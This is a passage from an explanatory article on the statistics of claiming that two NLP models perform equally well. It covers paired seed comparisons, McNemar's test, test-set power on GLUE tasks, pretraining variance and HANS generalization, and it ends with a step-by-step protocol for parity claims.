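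Five runs per model are also too few to show that the models are equally reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in less than 10% of its runs, a researcher needs 29 runs without a failure. Researchers who compare medians should therefore claim only that the models are equally good in typical runs.

### Comparing runs in pairs

Researchers can often get a narrower interval without extra runs by giving both models the same seeds and analysing the difference in scores for each seed. If seeds that raise one model's score tend to raise the other's, subtracting the scores removes much of the variation between seeds.

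Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, used this method on two versions of a Turkish encoder. The two shared most of their pretraining, but one finished it on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and the other on texts of up to 8,192. On TrGLUE, a Turkish counterpart of GLUE, the versions averaged 78.41 and 77.92 over five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.48. An unpaired test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference isn't significant.

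The differences for the five seeds were 0.79, 0.36, 0.65, 0.13 and 0.52. They are all positive and average 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The p-value drops to 0.013. The two versions' scores must have been correlated across seeds, with a correlation of about 0.87. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed about five times as many seeds for the same precision.

The 90% interval for this difference runs from about 0.25 to 0.73. The version that finished on shorter texts is better, and the two are also equivalent within a margin of one point but not within half a point.

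Pairing also helps explain the reversal in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (September 2026). Its original model scored 0.06 points higher than the first variant with fine-tuning seed 42 and 0.03 points lower with seed 44. Two equally good models would rank in a different order on two seeds about half the time, so the reversal is not evidence against the models being equally good.

The two paired differences give a 90% interval of −0.29 to +0.26 points for the variant's lead. Without pairing, the interval would extend 0.86 points in each direction, because both models scored about 0.4 points higher with seed 44. The paired result would support equality within 0.3 points, but two seeds provide very little evidence for any interval. The second variant led under both seeds, but a model with no advantage would beat a given rival under both one time in four.

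Sharing seeds works best when the models are closely related, as in both of these studies. Zhou and colleagues tested five seeds, including the popular 42, and found none that did better across tasks. If a seed's effect on one model is unrelated to its effect on the other, pairing five runs makes the interval about 15% wider on average, because the calculation uses fewer independent numbers.

The median of the paired differences can differ from the difference between the medians. Suppose one model scores 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 with five seeds, and the other scores 69, 70, 71, 72 and 68 with the same seeds. Both medians are 70, but the second model is one point better on four of the five seeds, so the median paired difference is 1.

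*Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) describes an equivalence test for the median difference, based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, so one extreme run has limited influence. Five seeds give only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the test can support parity at the 5% level only if all five differences lie inside the margin, and one failed run is enough to prevent that. With fewer than five pairs, the test cannot support parity at that level.

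### Comparing answers to the same questions

The calculations so far apply to scores on the 277 official RTE development examples. A claim that two models are equally good at entailment in general must also account for the uncertainty from testing on this particular set of questions, which running more seeds doesn't reduce.

Models can be paired here too, because they answer the same questions. On a two-answer task, the questions on which both models give the same answer don't affect the difference between their scores. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions on which they disagree. If only model A is right on b of them and only model B is right on c, the test calculates

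χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two fine-tuned models disagree on 40 RTE questions, and A is right on 23 of them and B on 17. A leads by six answers, or 2.2 points, but χ² is only 0.9. To be significant, the split would have to be at least 27 to 13, a lead of 5.1 points.

Equality is even harder to show this way. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, the 90% interval for the difference on new questions still extends 3.8 points either side of zero. A tie would show that the models are equal within one point only if they disagreed on at most two of the 277 questions. In Du and Nguyen's experiments, two runs of the *same* BERT-large model disagreed on about 38, so nobody can expect single runs of two models to agree that closely. Averaging each model over many seeds narrows the interval, but it stays too wide if the models tend to get different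 questions wrong.

The official test sets are larger. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated the smallest lead over the best existing model that each test set could detect with 80% power. They used the test answers of ten strong models to estimate how often such models agree, then used that estimate to predict the power of McNemar's test. For comparison, they collected the improvements claimed in 14 papers.

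| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable lead, in points | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was too small to confirm with the test set. Card and colleagues estimate that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, and suggest enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. RTE looks better because its improvements were still large in 2020. But most papers use its development set, which has less than a tenth as many examples as the test set. If models agree about as often on both sets, the smallest detectable lead on the development set is about four points.

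Low power also distorts the differences that researchers do find. With five seeds per model on RTE and a standard deviation of 2.5, a difference must reach about 3.6 points to be significant. If the true lead is one point, the measured lead in the few experiments that detect it will typically be more than three times as large. Card and colleagues warn that such results can even show the worse model ahead.

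Their figures apply to two finished models and don't account for variation between seeds. A researcher comparing training methods has to allow for both that variation and the limited size of the test set.

### Chance in pretraining

If only one pretrained copy of each model is tested, runs with different fine-tuning seeds can show that the two copies are equally good, but not that the methods used to produce them are. The same limit applies to claims that one method is better.

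Sellam and colleagues made a comparison that takes this into account. They tested whether BERT-base improves if pretraining lasts two million updates instead of one million. They had both versions for five pretraining seeds, so they could compare them in pairs with the Multi-Bootstrap.

| Task | One million updates | Two million updates | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 84.4 | 0.7 | below 0.001 |
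| RTE | 64.4 | 65.5 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| MRPC | 86.1 | 86.0 | −0.1 | 0.56 |

The largest gain from longer pretraining was on RTE, but only the smaller gain on MNLI was significant. The lack of significance on RTE doesn't show that longer pretraining makes no difference there. The p-value implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.6 to +2.8 points, which is compatible with no gain and with a gain much larger than the one on MNLI.

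Fine-tuned models also agreed with each other unusually rarely on RTE. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the same answer on only 74.3% of its examples, and two from different copies agreed on 73.0%. On the other GLUE classification tasks, agreement was about 90% or higher. Luck can therefore have a large effect on any single comparison on RTE.

Leaving out a source of chance makes the interval too narrow, which makes both differences and parity too easy to claim. Sellam and colleagues show this in a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.13 when they resampled both. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found a significant difference in loss between two runs of one model design, with seeds 42 and 137. The difference was probably real, but it can't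 show that one design is better than another because both runs used the same design.

The ranking of two methods can also change with the seed used for continued pretraining, even from a shared starting point. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, the best method led ordinary continued pretraining by 69.05 to 68.99 on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. With another pretraining seed, ordinary continued pretraining led by 69.27 to 69.02. The fine-tuning seed was 42 each time.

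Pretraining many copies of a model takes a lot of compute. Each of the 25 BERT-base copies took about four and a half days on 16 Cloud TPUs. Most researchers will have one copy of each model. They can still make a useful claim if they limit it to those two copies, and a user choosing between two models to download needs nothing more.

### Equal scores and unequal abilities

Even a well-supported claim that two models are equally good applies only to the scores it is based on. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by McCoy, Min and Linzen, describes 100 BERT-base runs that scored so closely on MNLI that any two would pass an equivalence test with a sensible margin, yet their scores on HANS were far apart.

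Almost all of the difference came from one of the six main categories in HANS, the pairs on which the lexical overlap rule fails. Accuracy in this category ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On one type of pair in the category (for example, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager"), it ranged from 4% to 76%. With a standard deviation of 12 points, even a margin of five points requires 31 seeds per model when the observed difference is zero.

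The runs may also belong to distinct groups, which a median would hide. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that did well on these pairs and those that did badly lie in separate valleys of the loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that MNLI's training examples do little to favor one valley over another, so the seed determines which one a model reaches.

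This pattern also appears in image classification, where models that are interchangeable on familiar data can differ more on unfamiliar data. When Jordan trained an image classifier 1,000 times, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs but 0.26 points on sketches, which it had not seen in training.

An average can also hide differences between models. Yılmaz and colleagues describe their encoder as tied with two others on TabiBench, a broader Turkish benchmark, where the three averages lie between 77.58 and 77.92. Each score comes from a single run, so "tied" can only mean that the order is unknown. The gaps are much larger in individual categories, where their encoder beats TabiBERT by 3.6 points at finding computer code and trails it by 2.2 points at labelling words. The similar averages are therefore a poor reason to treat the two as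 equal for either task.

### A protocol for a parity claim

1. State the claim precisely. It can be about two released models or two training methods, and about the benchmark's own examples or the task in general. A claim about methods needs several pretrained copies of each.
2. Before the main runs, fix the margin, the summary (mean or median) and the definition of a failed run. Give the margin in answers as well as points.
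3. Estimate the spread from a few pilot runs and calculate how many seeds the margin requires. If the number is out of reach, choose a more stable training recipe, a larger task or a wider margin, and say so.
4. Run both models yourself, with the same labelled data, the same search over settings and the same seeds. Yılmaz and colleagues repeated a published evaluation of ModernBERT-TR and scored it 0.6 points lower, which is more than many margins allow.
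5. Publish every score, the number of failures and the 90% interval for the difference, next to the margin. Use the paired differences if the seeds are shared.
6. Report how often the models give different answers. If the claim is about an ability such as entailment, add a test like HANS.
7. Claim parity only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Otherwise, report the largest difference that the interval still allows: "The new model may be up to three points worse on RTE" is more useful than "the new model matches the baseline".
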